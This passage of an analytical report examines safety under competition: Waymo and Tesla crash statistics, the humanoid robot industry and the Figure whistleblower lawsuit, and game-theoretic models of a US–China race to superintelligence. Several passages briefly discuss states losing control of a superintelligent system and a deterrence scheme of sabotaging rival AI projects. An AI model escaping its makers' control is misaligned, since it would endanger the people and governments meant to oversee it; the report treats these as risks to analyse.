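| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injury | 92% |
| 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% |
| 220 million | Crashes with serious or fatal injuries | 94% |
| 270 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% |

The first two rows and the fourth come from peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The last two rows come from Waymo itself. Waymo (2026) published the 94% figure in June, and the company has since extended the analysis to the end of June 2026. All the crash comparisons count every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault.

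Waymo says its cars had 47 fewer serious crashes over the 220 million miles than human drivers would have had. If that is 94% fewer, human drivers would have had about 50 and Waymo had three. With a count that small, chance could have affected the percentage noticeably. The usual 95% range for the long-run number is 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between about 82% and 99% if the human figure is right. For crashes with any injury, Waymo had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025, and these larger counts give a narrower range of 79% to 85%.

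Road deaths are rarer still, at roughly one for every 80 million miles Americans drive, so even 270 million miles are too few to measure precisely how Waymo changes the risk of dying.

The human figure is more debatable, because Waymo's cars are new and well equipped while many people drive old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that allowed for this. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern safety aids, so better cars account for very little of the gap.

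Location could matter more. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmarks come from the same cities and the same kinds of street, so the comparison is fair for those places, but it gives little evidence of how the cars would compare with human drivers on a mountain road in snow.

Waymo also does most of the calculations itself, though it has to report its crashes to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the insurer Swiss Re worked on the claims research. A company could still choose a benchmark that makes its cars look safer than they are. But to account for all of an 82% reduction, the benchmark would have to overstate human drivers' injury crashes more than fivefold, and the insurance claims also suggest a reduction.

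### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. Like Waymo, it must report crashes to NHTSA, but it has asked the agency to keep its descriptions of them confidential. NHTSA's crash reports don't include the miles each fleet has driven, so readers can't calculate Tesla's crash rate from them alone.

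Early results from a small fleet would prove little either way. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have one serious crash about every 4.4 million miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have an 80% chance of driving its first million miles without one. A fleet would need to drive about 13 million miles without a serious crash to give 95% confidence that it was safer than a human driver.

Miles driven with an employee on board are also poor evidence of how the car drives alone. In the San Francisco study, automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as ordinary drivers did, and the safety drivers helped keep that rate down. We can't yet tell from Tesla's record whether a late entrant can catch up without being less safe.

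### Whether caution won

Uber and Cruise are out of the race and Waymo is far ahead, but this outcome alone is weak evidence that the most careful company won. If three equally careful companies each had an independent 30% chance of a crash bad enough to end their programme, there would be a 63% chance that at least one failed and at least one survived. The survivors would then look more careful than the companies that failed.

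Money is another explanation. Alphabet could pay for years of testing with little revenue, while General Motors gave up partly because of the cost. A careful company with less money might have run out before anyone learned how safe its cars were, and we would now count it as having lost the race.

Luck also played a part in the Cruise crash, since a human driver caused the first collision and any robotaxi could have been in the next lane. But the Cruise car then drove on with a woman underneath it, and Cruise misreported what had happened. In Tempe, Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Luck doesn't explain these failures, and the official findings about them are better evidence for the value of caution than Waymo's survival is.

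Waymo has expanded quickly of late, adding about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, seven times as many as in its entire first study. Its history is consistent with a company that held back while it had little evidence and expanded quickly once it had more. A rule that kept every company slow would have prevented that expansion and, if Waymo's estimate of the injury crashes its cars have avoided is right, several hundred of those crashes would have happened.

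### How far the lessons reach

The protein study supports the basic claim that people hurry when they fear a rival, and that hurried work is worse. It is stronger evidence than the online race experiment because the scientists were doing their real jobs, with their careers at stake. But the harm was a low-quality structure that another team could redo for $120,000, and a catastrophe caused by a hurried AI developer would be much harder to put right.

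The driving cases are closer to AI in one respect, since strangers bore the harm. That harm was hard to ignore because a car crash happens in public, at a known place, and the police can see whose car it was. A crash also injures only a few people at a time, and an insurer can price the risk from millions of earlier crashes. California could also take away Cruise's permit, and the company lost a market after one crash. A company in that position has a selfish reason to be careful even with a rival close behind.

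Frontier AI has little of this oversight. In the United States a developer doesn't need a permit to train a model, so regulators have none to suspend. Much of the risk arises in training and internal use, which outsiders can't see unless the developer tells them. Cruise misled regulators about a crash on a city street, which suggests that a company's own account of what happened inside its data centre would be hard to rely on. Humanoid robots will be more like cars, because people will at least see accidents such as falls.

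Safety is also harder to show statistically for AI. Waymo could show that its cars were safer because serious crashes are common enough to count and bad enough to matter, but not so bad that a few of them ended the experiment. As with safety tests, ruling out a failure rate of one in n with 95% confidence takes about 3n trials without a failure, which is how the 13 million miles were calculated. If a failure might happen once in a million uses of a model, the test takes about three million uses, which a popular chatbot reaches quickly. But a catastrophe that might happen once in a hundred generations of models would take about 300 generations to rule out, and developers will have built whatever they are racing towards long before then.

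## Humanoid robot makers and their safety record

A driverless car does one physical job. Full automation would also need machines that cook, clean, nurse and build. Specialised machines could do much of this work, as dishwashers and combine harvesters already do. Makers of humanoid robots are betting that one general-purpose design, built in the millions, will be cheaper than thousands of specialised ones.

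### Body, control model and data

A humanoid robot's body consists of motors, joints, sensors, batteries and hands. A control model turns camera images and a person's requests into movement. Many makers use a vision-language-action model, which works much like a chatbot but produces joint movements instead of words. According to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), makers are combining these models with world models, which predict how a scene will change, so that robots can handle longer tasks.

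Chatbots learned from text already on the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on how to fold a towel. People can create this data by steering a robot through the task by remote control while it records the camera images and the position of every joint. A model trained on many of these recordings learns to predict what the person would do next. Robots can also practise on their own, or record data while they work for customers.

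Early deployment is valuable even if it earns little money. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that millions of Tesla cars supply driving data, but that the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, has no such fleet. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in its Optimus Academy. A rival with 100 robots practising for the same hours each day would need 100 days to record as much data as 10,000 Tesla robots would record in one.

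More data should improve a company's robots, which should increase sales and bring in more data. It is unclear how long a lead gained this way would last, because rivals could train their robots in simulation or pay people to record themselves at work. But a company that delays sales until its robots work well goes without data it could use to improve them. Eric Guo, founder of the Chinese maker AI² Robotics, said his company's main aim was to make robots usable before the technology was perfect, according to a February 2026 article in Mint. The company's robots already work in a television panel factory and push luggage carts at airports.

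### Shipments, valuations and targets

Chinese companies sell most of the world's humanoid robots. They took the top six places in the research firm Omdia's ranking of 2025 shipments, and only two American companies, one of them Figure, made the top ten, according to the Czech financial site Patria.cz. Worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 were roughly four to five times those of a year earlier, though counts differ.

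| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Agibot's share of these | Unitree's share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | About 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | Not given |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone | Not given | Not given |

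The first count comes from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), the second from The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), the third from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), and the last from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

Such counts can differ partly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. Agibot sells some robots with a human-like torso on wheels, and Unitree argues that these should not count. Estimates of China's share also differ. Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 97% of shipments to Chinese makers. IDC puts China's share at 77.9%, though this may refer to where the customers were rather than the makers.

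Investors nevertheless value the leading American company, Figure, far more highly. In April 2026, it was worth at least $39 billion, while Apptronik, also American, was worth about $5 billion. The Chinese makers Galbot and AI² Robotics were worth about $3 billion each. Unitree, which sells thousands of robots a year, expected to be valued at nearly $6 billion when it listed its shares, according to NDTV Profit's *How Trump's Ban On Cheap Chinese Humanoids May Stunt US Robotics*. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, says investors see American start-ups as possible AI platforms and Chinese ones as makers of industrial hardware.

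Figure forecasts that it will have more than 200,000 robots in use by 2029 and earn $9 billion in revenue from them, according to Thubron in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* Its valuation is more than four times that revenue. A company with such a valuation has to keep investors convinced that it will be among the winners, years before it has the sales to justify it.

Tesla has the largest production targets of any humanoid robot maker but has so far published no output figures. In January 2025, Musk said Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, though he doubted it would reach the full number. In April 2026 the robot was still largely in development. On 21 October, Tesla announced that it had started production at its factory in Fremont, California, on a line that replaced two of its car models. In its letter to shareholders, Tesla described the line as being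 in "initial ramp" and gave neither a price nor a number of robots, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) reports that Musk's goal for the end of 2027 is to produce 20,000 Optimus robots a week. At that rate, Tesla would build about as many humanoids every week as the whole industry shipped in the first half of 2026. The headline of TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* adds that Optimus production is ramping up "to hit 20,000 robots a week", which readers could mistake for current output. Tesla's own announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), contains no weekly figure.

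In June, Ren (2026) reported in *China's EV giants challenge Tesla in race to commercialise humanoid robots* that the Chinese carmakers BYD and Xpeng were speeding up plans to mass-produce humanoids. BYD wants to sell them through its car dealers but has given no date for mass production.

### Cities that buy robots, and a country that bars them

By February 2026, China had more than 140 humanoid makers, and local governments were helping them at almost every stage. Beijing, Shenzhen and other cities had set up investment funds worth more than $26 billion since late 2024, according to Morgan Stanley. Chinese makers announced orders worth just over $300 million in the second half of 2025, so the funds were worth more than 40 years of orders at that rate.

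Fred Yang, founder of the Suzhou robot maker UniX AI, said some local governments offer land and offices free for three years and at half price for the next three. Some also pay about 10% of a buyer's costs, which would take $1,260 off UniX AI's cheapest model. Government agencies and state-owned companies also buy humanoids for museums, events and traffic control. These purchases give makers revenue and data before many private customers want the robots.

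China built its electric car industry in much the same way. That industry now competes worldwide, but it went through a period of hundreds of brands, steep price cuts and widespread losses. In November 2025, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that robot makers could repeat this by flooding the market with near-identical humanoids. Regulators have since tightened their checks on robot companies that want to sell shares, and the government is drafting technical standards, partly to push out unqualified makers.

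The United States has so far relied mainly on restricting imports. In February 2026, the White House was reportedly working on an executive order to boost American robotics. In July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred US sales of new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids. *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), by the American law firm Mintz, says that previously approved models can stay on the market and that the Department of War can grant exceptions. In October, President Trump signed a proclamation declaring that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. It imposed no tariffs but ordered talks with trading partners, with a report due by about 26 April 2027. The Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) notes that the proclamation also raises the possibility of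 paying companies to invest in American production.

The import rule also causes problems for American makers. An official said it covers robots assembled in the United States if more than 35% of their parts come from abroad, according to TAG24's *Humanoid robots manufactured abroad banned by Trump administration*. Tesla expects to rely on Chinese suppliers for joint screws and hand motors. Many American laboratories do research on cheap Chinese robots, such as a four-legged Unitree model that costs about $4,600.

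Less competition from cheap imports could lead American makers to take more time, or it could lead them to hurry, because the first one ready can sell to a market that its Chinese rivals can't easily enter.

### Whether humanoids are useful yet

Most humanoids don't yet do the work that would justify this competition. Counterpoint found that, of those shipped in the first half of 2026, 33.6% went into entertainment, 27% into research and data collection, and 19% into guiding visitors in public places. Another 12.8%, or about 2,800 robots, went into manufacturing, and 4.9% went into logistics.

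Smart Analytics Global's founder gives a more favorable figure, saying that more than 70% of shipments go to "industrial and commercial" uses. This may be consistent with Counterpoint's breakdown if "commercial" includes robots dancing at trade fairs, since all the uses Counterpoint lists except research and data add up to 70.3%.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks humanoid robot makers are taking the wrong approach. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, he argued that people handle objects largely by touch, using thousands of sensors in the skin of each hand. Videos of people at work don't record what their hands felt, and most remote-control data doesn't record touch either, so a model trained on them would lack this information. Brooks expects that successful robots will eventually have wheels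 and grippers suited to the job, even if people still call them humanoids. He has a commercial interest in this view because he also founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

Reliability is a further difficulty. Suppose that clearing up a kitchen takes 50 separate movements and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets through all of them is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

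If each movement succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance of completing the whole task is 95%. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes needs less precision, but some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, are hard to correct.

The makers accept much of this. Musk calls the hands the toughest part of Optimus and says the robot still needs work before it can handle open-ended tasks. The makers say more data and better hands will solve the problem, and Figure has put touch sensors in the fingertips of its third robot. Chatbots did improve greatly once they had enough data, but that data already existed. Wang Xingxing of Unitree told Campbell that if robots perform badly in one kind of work, makers can move them to another. That would keep a robot company in business but would not achieve full automation.

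If Brooks is right, early deployment mostly collects the wrong data, and the companies that hurried to deploy will have gained little by hurrying.

### What a falling or hacked robot can do

A humanoid can hurt people by striking, crushing or falling on them. The energy it releases in a fall is roughly

E = mgh

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and h is how far its centre of mass drops. For a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, E is about 530 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from 11 metres. A person underneath would absorb only part of it, but that could still be enough for a serious injury.

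Small robots are much less dangerous than full-sized ones. A robot half as tall with the same proportions has an eighth of the mass and falls half as far, so its fall releases a sixteenth of the energy. A good safety record for small robots at shows would therefore be weak evidence that full-sized robots are safe in kitchens.

The need to balance also complicates the usual safety measure, the emergency stop. When an operator cuts the power to a factory arm bolted to the floor, its brakes lock and it stops, but a walking robot that loses power falls over. Wheeled robots with a stable base avoid this problem, so the machines that Unitree does not count as humanoids may be safer to work beside.

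Existing safety standards are mostly written for machines that stay upright without active balancing. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and covers robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on how hard they may press or strike. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots. ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance, was still a draft in 2025. Until makers and customers agree on a test for such robots, buyers have to rely heavily on the makers to know whether they are safe.

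Attackers could also use robots to cause harm. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published flaws in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree robots, including two humanoids. Someone within range could take full control of a robot, and one infected robot could infect others nearby. The FCC cited remote takeover and spying among its reasons for barring foreign robots, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*. The White House task force behind the decision also pointed to a French programmer who reportedly accessed data from thousands of robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company DJI.

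The import rule leaves approved Chinese models on sale, and it doesn't address badly secured American robots, which would be just as easy to take over. The FCC allows some software updates for existing models until at least 2029, so their makers can still repair flaws.

### The lawsuit against Figure

The most detailed claims that haste has made robots less safe come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

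*'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), by the blogger Mike Kalil, describes the complaint in more detail. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests, Figure's second robot struck with more than 20 times the force that causes pain, enough to break an adult's skull. He says a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash and narrowly missing an employee. According to the complaint, Figure dropped a plan to certify its emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

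Gruendel also says he wrote a safety plan that Figure showed to investors, then cut back heavily after they invested. Figure fired him on 2 September 2025. He says the firing came days after his last complaints and weeks after a raise and a good review, and that the company's stated reason was a "change in business direction".

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had fired Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. In June 2025, Gruendel had praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" in a post about its battery, though employees often speak well of their employers in public. These accounts date from the first days of the case, before Figure had filed a response, and none mentions a ruling. The allegations remain one side's version, and Robotics and Automation News (2025) also treats them as unproven.

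A verdict might not settle whether the robots were dangerous. As the law firm DDG explains, one of the California laws behind the claim protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation. Another presumes retaliation if an employer fires someone within 90 days of a complaint, unless the employer can show otherwise. Gruendel could therefore win even if his fears about the robots were mistaken. If the court finds he was fired for poor performance, he could lose even though the fears were justified.

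### Conditions for a race to the bottom

Gruendel's allegations are the only direct evidence here that haste has lowered robot safety. Even if they were all true, they would not prove that competition was the cause. He blames the push to reach the market and the wish to impress investors, but a start-up with no rivals would also want customers and money.

There is also no accident record like Waymo's. Makers announce how many robots they have shipped, but not how many hours the robots have worked near people or how many people they have hurt. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours of work near people, a maker would need about 300,000 such hours without an injury. Fifty robots that each worked 6,000 hours a year near people could reach that total in one year, but many factory robots work in closed-off areas.

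However, several conditions for a race to the bottom are in place. Companies gain data by deploying robots early, the main standard for balancing robots was still unfinished recently, and more than 140 Chinese makers may soon compete on price. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

Other conditions favour safety. A factory that buys robots has reason to demand proof that they are safe, and the staff to check it, because a bad accident would hurt its own workers and force it to stop production. Like Tsoy's travel agencies, it would pay for safety it could see. A family has the same reason to care about safety but can't measure how hard a robot hits, and its visitors have no say in the purchase. Figure, Tesla and several other makers aim to sell robots for homes as well as factories, so the safety that factories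 demand may not protect everyone near a robot.

Tesla does not plan to deliver Optimus to outside customers until late 2027, after more work on its reliability and service life, although Chinese companies are already shipping thousands of humanoids. The delay may reflect caution, but it doesn't show whether Tesla would hold back a robot that was ready for work, because it loses few sales by holding back one that isn't.

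## The United States and China: models of rival states and what the governments have done

Robot subsidies and import bans are part of a wider contest between the United States and China over AI. A state that loses a race for advanced AI might no longer be able to deter its rival's armed forces and have no higher authority to turn to, whereas a company that loses a market can sell something else, and the law still protects what it owns.

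Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leading AI companies don't want to slow down without some assurance that their competitors won't take advantage. A national law could give them that assurance, because courts would enforce it against all of them. No court can enforce a promise between the United States and China, so an agreement lasts only as long as both governments prefer to keep it.

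Governments also know less about each other's AI than rival companies know about each other's, because anyone can pay to test a company's commercial model, but armies don't sell access to theirs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measures of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could both believe they were ahead and go to war because each expected to win.

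### When racing pays

Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If one races alone, it gains 30 and the other loses 30. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so their gains and losses average out to zero. Each state loses 100 in a disaster, whoever causes it. At the lower of two risk levels, the chance of disaster is 10% if one state races and 20% if both do. At the higher level, the chances are 40% and 60%.

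| A state's expected payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 at either risk | −40 at the lower risk, −70 at the higher |
| State races | +20 at the lower risk, −10 at the higher | −20 at the lower risk, −60 at the higher |

At the lower risk, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, and both will race. At the higher risk, they face a trust dilemma, in which both want neither to race but neither wants to be the only one holding back. A state that races alone expects to lose 10, so it will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing.

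One game turns into the other when the expected loss from disaster when racing alone equals the gain from winning, which here happens at a 30% chance of disaster. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a similar condition in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research institute RAND, where mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from the risk exceeds the first-mover advantage.

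If joining the race would raise the chance of disaster by more than 30 percentage points, a state does best to hold back even when its rival races, because the added danger outweighs what it could gain by winning. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about the size of the risk. Two officials who agree about everything else will recommend opposite policies if one puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other puts it at 50%.

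### Moving first at an expected loss

In Tan's own model, two states watch the value of AGI grow, and each can deploy it at any time. Let V be its value to the first state to deploy it, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the damage that each state suffers if it isn't. In the simplest version, the second state gets nothing from a safe system but suffers just as much from an unsafe one. The expected payoffs are

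First state: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second state: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares them. Going first is better than going second whenever πV is more than I, however large D is. But the first state gains overall only if πV is more than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each state would deploy to stop the other from going first, although it expects to lose by doing so.

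Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and an unsafe system would do 100 of damage to each state. A state prefers going first if V is above 12.5, but expects a gain only if V is above 37.5. If V is 25, the first state expects to lose 10 and the second expects to lose 20. If the damage doubles to 200, the expected losses rise to 30 and 40, and going first is still better. The threshold for expecting a gain rises from 37.5 to 62.5, but the threshold for preferring to go first stays at 12.5, so greater damage does not deter either state in this model.

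The result depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, both would get 0, which is better than losing 10. Tan explains that the RAND model covers the choice of whether to start a race, while his covers a race already under way. His states are in effect choosing within the right-hand column of the table. He places the current race between the United States and China in the suicide region, but only as an illustration, since nobody knows how likely AGI is to be safe.

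States hurry even more if each trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Both can believe this, though at most one can be right. In the example, if a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, it will deploy once V passes 6.25 instead of 12.5, and a larger D makes it deploy even sooner.

Tan proposes that the first state should either share the prize or post a deposit that it loses if it deploys an unsafe system. With the original numbers, giving the second state 40% of the prize, or requiring a deposit of 200, would delay deployment until V reached 62.5, the point at which the two states together could expect to gain. Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and intends deposits mainly for smaller disasters. Even then, some authority would have to hold the money, which is much harder to arrange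 between states than between companies. Sharing the prize, like a windfall clause, is weak because nobody could make the winner pay.

### When the reasons for racing favour restraint

Some advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, perhaps by letting it destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts this for the sake of argument. It also assumes that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival, and argues that these assumptions make racing a bad idea.

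If China believed that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this risk only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or thought it could win. If China didn't understand the stakes, it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race. The project would be difficult to hide because of its buildings, power use and supply chains. And if China thought it could win, the race would be close, which would leave no spare time for safety.

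Spying creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Even without a war, a system that could defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that it would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities rose very fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Fast progress would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. If its makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This would undermine the usual American reason for racing, to protect democracy.

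They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, read to match their definition of the game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine.

How much trust a state needs depends heavily on the payoffs. At the higher risk in the earlier table, a state would need to be at least 50% sure of its rival. A decisive military advantage also makes misplaced trust more harmful, so a state needs more trust. This partly counters Katzke and Futerman's claim that the dangers of a race make cooperation easier.

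They also describe how a cautious government might still choose to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they would build it. But even an imperfect agreement would reverse the decision if it lowered the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

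*The Manhattan Trap* addresses people who expect a decisive military advantage. A government could also race for the economic growth that Binder expects full automation to bring. Katzke and Futerman distinguish keeping a general lead in technology from racing to superintelligence, but a company that automates its own AI research may be doing both.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", a scheme modelled on nuclear deterrence in which states rely on threats instead of trust. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with hidden cyberattacks and moving on to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that in an open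 race, officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse.

The scheme's advantage is that neither side has to believe the other's promises. But a government has to know when to act, and AI improves step by step, without an event as unmistakable as a missile launch. The government would have to decide from poor information which of its rival's training runs to stop.

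Sabotage may also fail. If a state spread its project over four sites, and an attack on each had an independent 80% chance of success, the attacker would have a 41% chance of disabling all four. Even then, copies of the software could survive elsewhere. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply to the proposal *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another to stop work that looks harmless. They think a state might take that risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat of attack would therefore be hardest to believe early on, when sabotage could still be limited, and easiest to believe when the danger was greatest.

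The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures a nuclear power would take to protect its weapons. If he is right, a country could still deter an attack after losing the AI race, so it would have less reason to race or to sabotage its rival. But a government might not want to risk its survival on his being right. Rendall and colleagues warn that states could become quick to strike in a crisis even if their fears were unfounded. They also expect an AI race to make a war over Taiwan more likely, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

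### What Washington has done

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, relied on private companies instead. It aimed to remove regulations that slowed them down, speed up permits for data centres and sell American AI to allies. It also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for government tests of security risks in frontier models, but it set no limit on how fast companies could develop AI.

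The United States has tried to slow China mainly through export controls. In October 2022, it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules over the next two years. The Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 but allowed its sale again that summer. In December 2025, Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200.

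In November 2026, the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that few orders had come from China because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States acted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In an interview the same week, Trump suggested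 he might allow sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival powerful chips. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of limits on chip sales to China as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. But officials may also have hoped to earn money from the sales or to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Trump has acknowledged that China will make its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them.

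Trump's public statements in the autumn of 2026 combined competition with some cooperation. After returning from meeting Xi, he said on 20 November that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI of any kind. Bessent said the same day that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, read this as an attempt to manage the risks jointly while the United States kept its technological advantage.

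### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, covers fields from science and manufacturing to public services. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan support AI Plus and call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. China could meet all these goals without trying to build superintelligence.

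Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have almost entirely created the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government treats their products as essential to national security.

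Chinese companies also let anyone download some of their best models, which would be odd for a government to allow if it saw them as the basis of military dominance. If Beijing expected AGI within a few years and thought it would be decisive, it would have reason to buy as many H200s as it could. The small number of orders suggests that it worries more about depending on American suppliers, who could cut it off at any time.

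But DeepSeek and Alibaba are openly aiming for AGI. A secret state project is also possible, since a government that wanted to surprise its rival wouldn't announce one. Katzke and Futerman's point about buildings and power supplies suggests that a very large secret project is less likely, but a government could direct existing companies' work without building anything new.

The Chinese government's intentions may also matter less than participants in the debate suggest. If companies can reach AGI by continuing to improve commercial models, a Chinese company could do so even if its government never decides to race. However, Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing because Americans insist that it already is.

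### Talks between the two governments

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are only about systems far more capable than people.

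On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rendall and colleagues think that joint work on safety could succeed even if other cooperation failed. Such work would make it more likely that whichever country finished first knew how to control what it had built. However, some safety techniques also make models more useful, so each side may hesitate to share its best ones.

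Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

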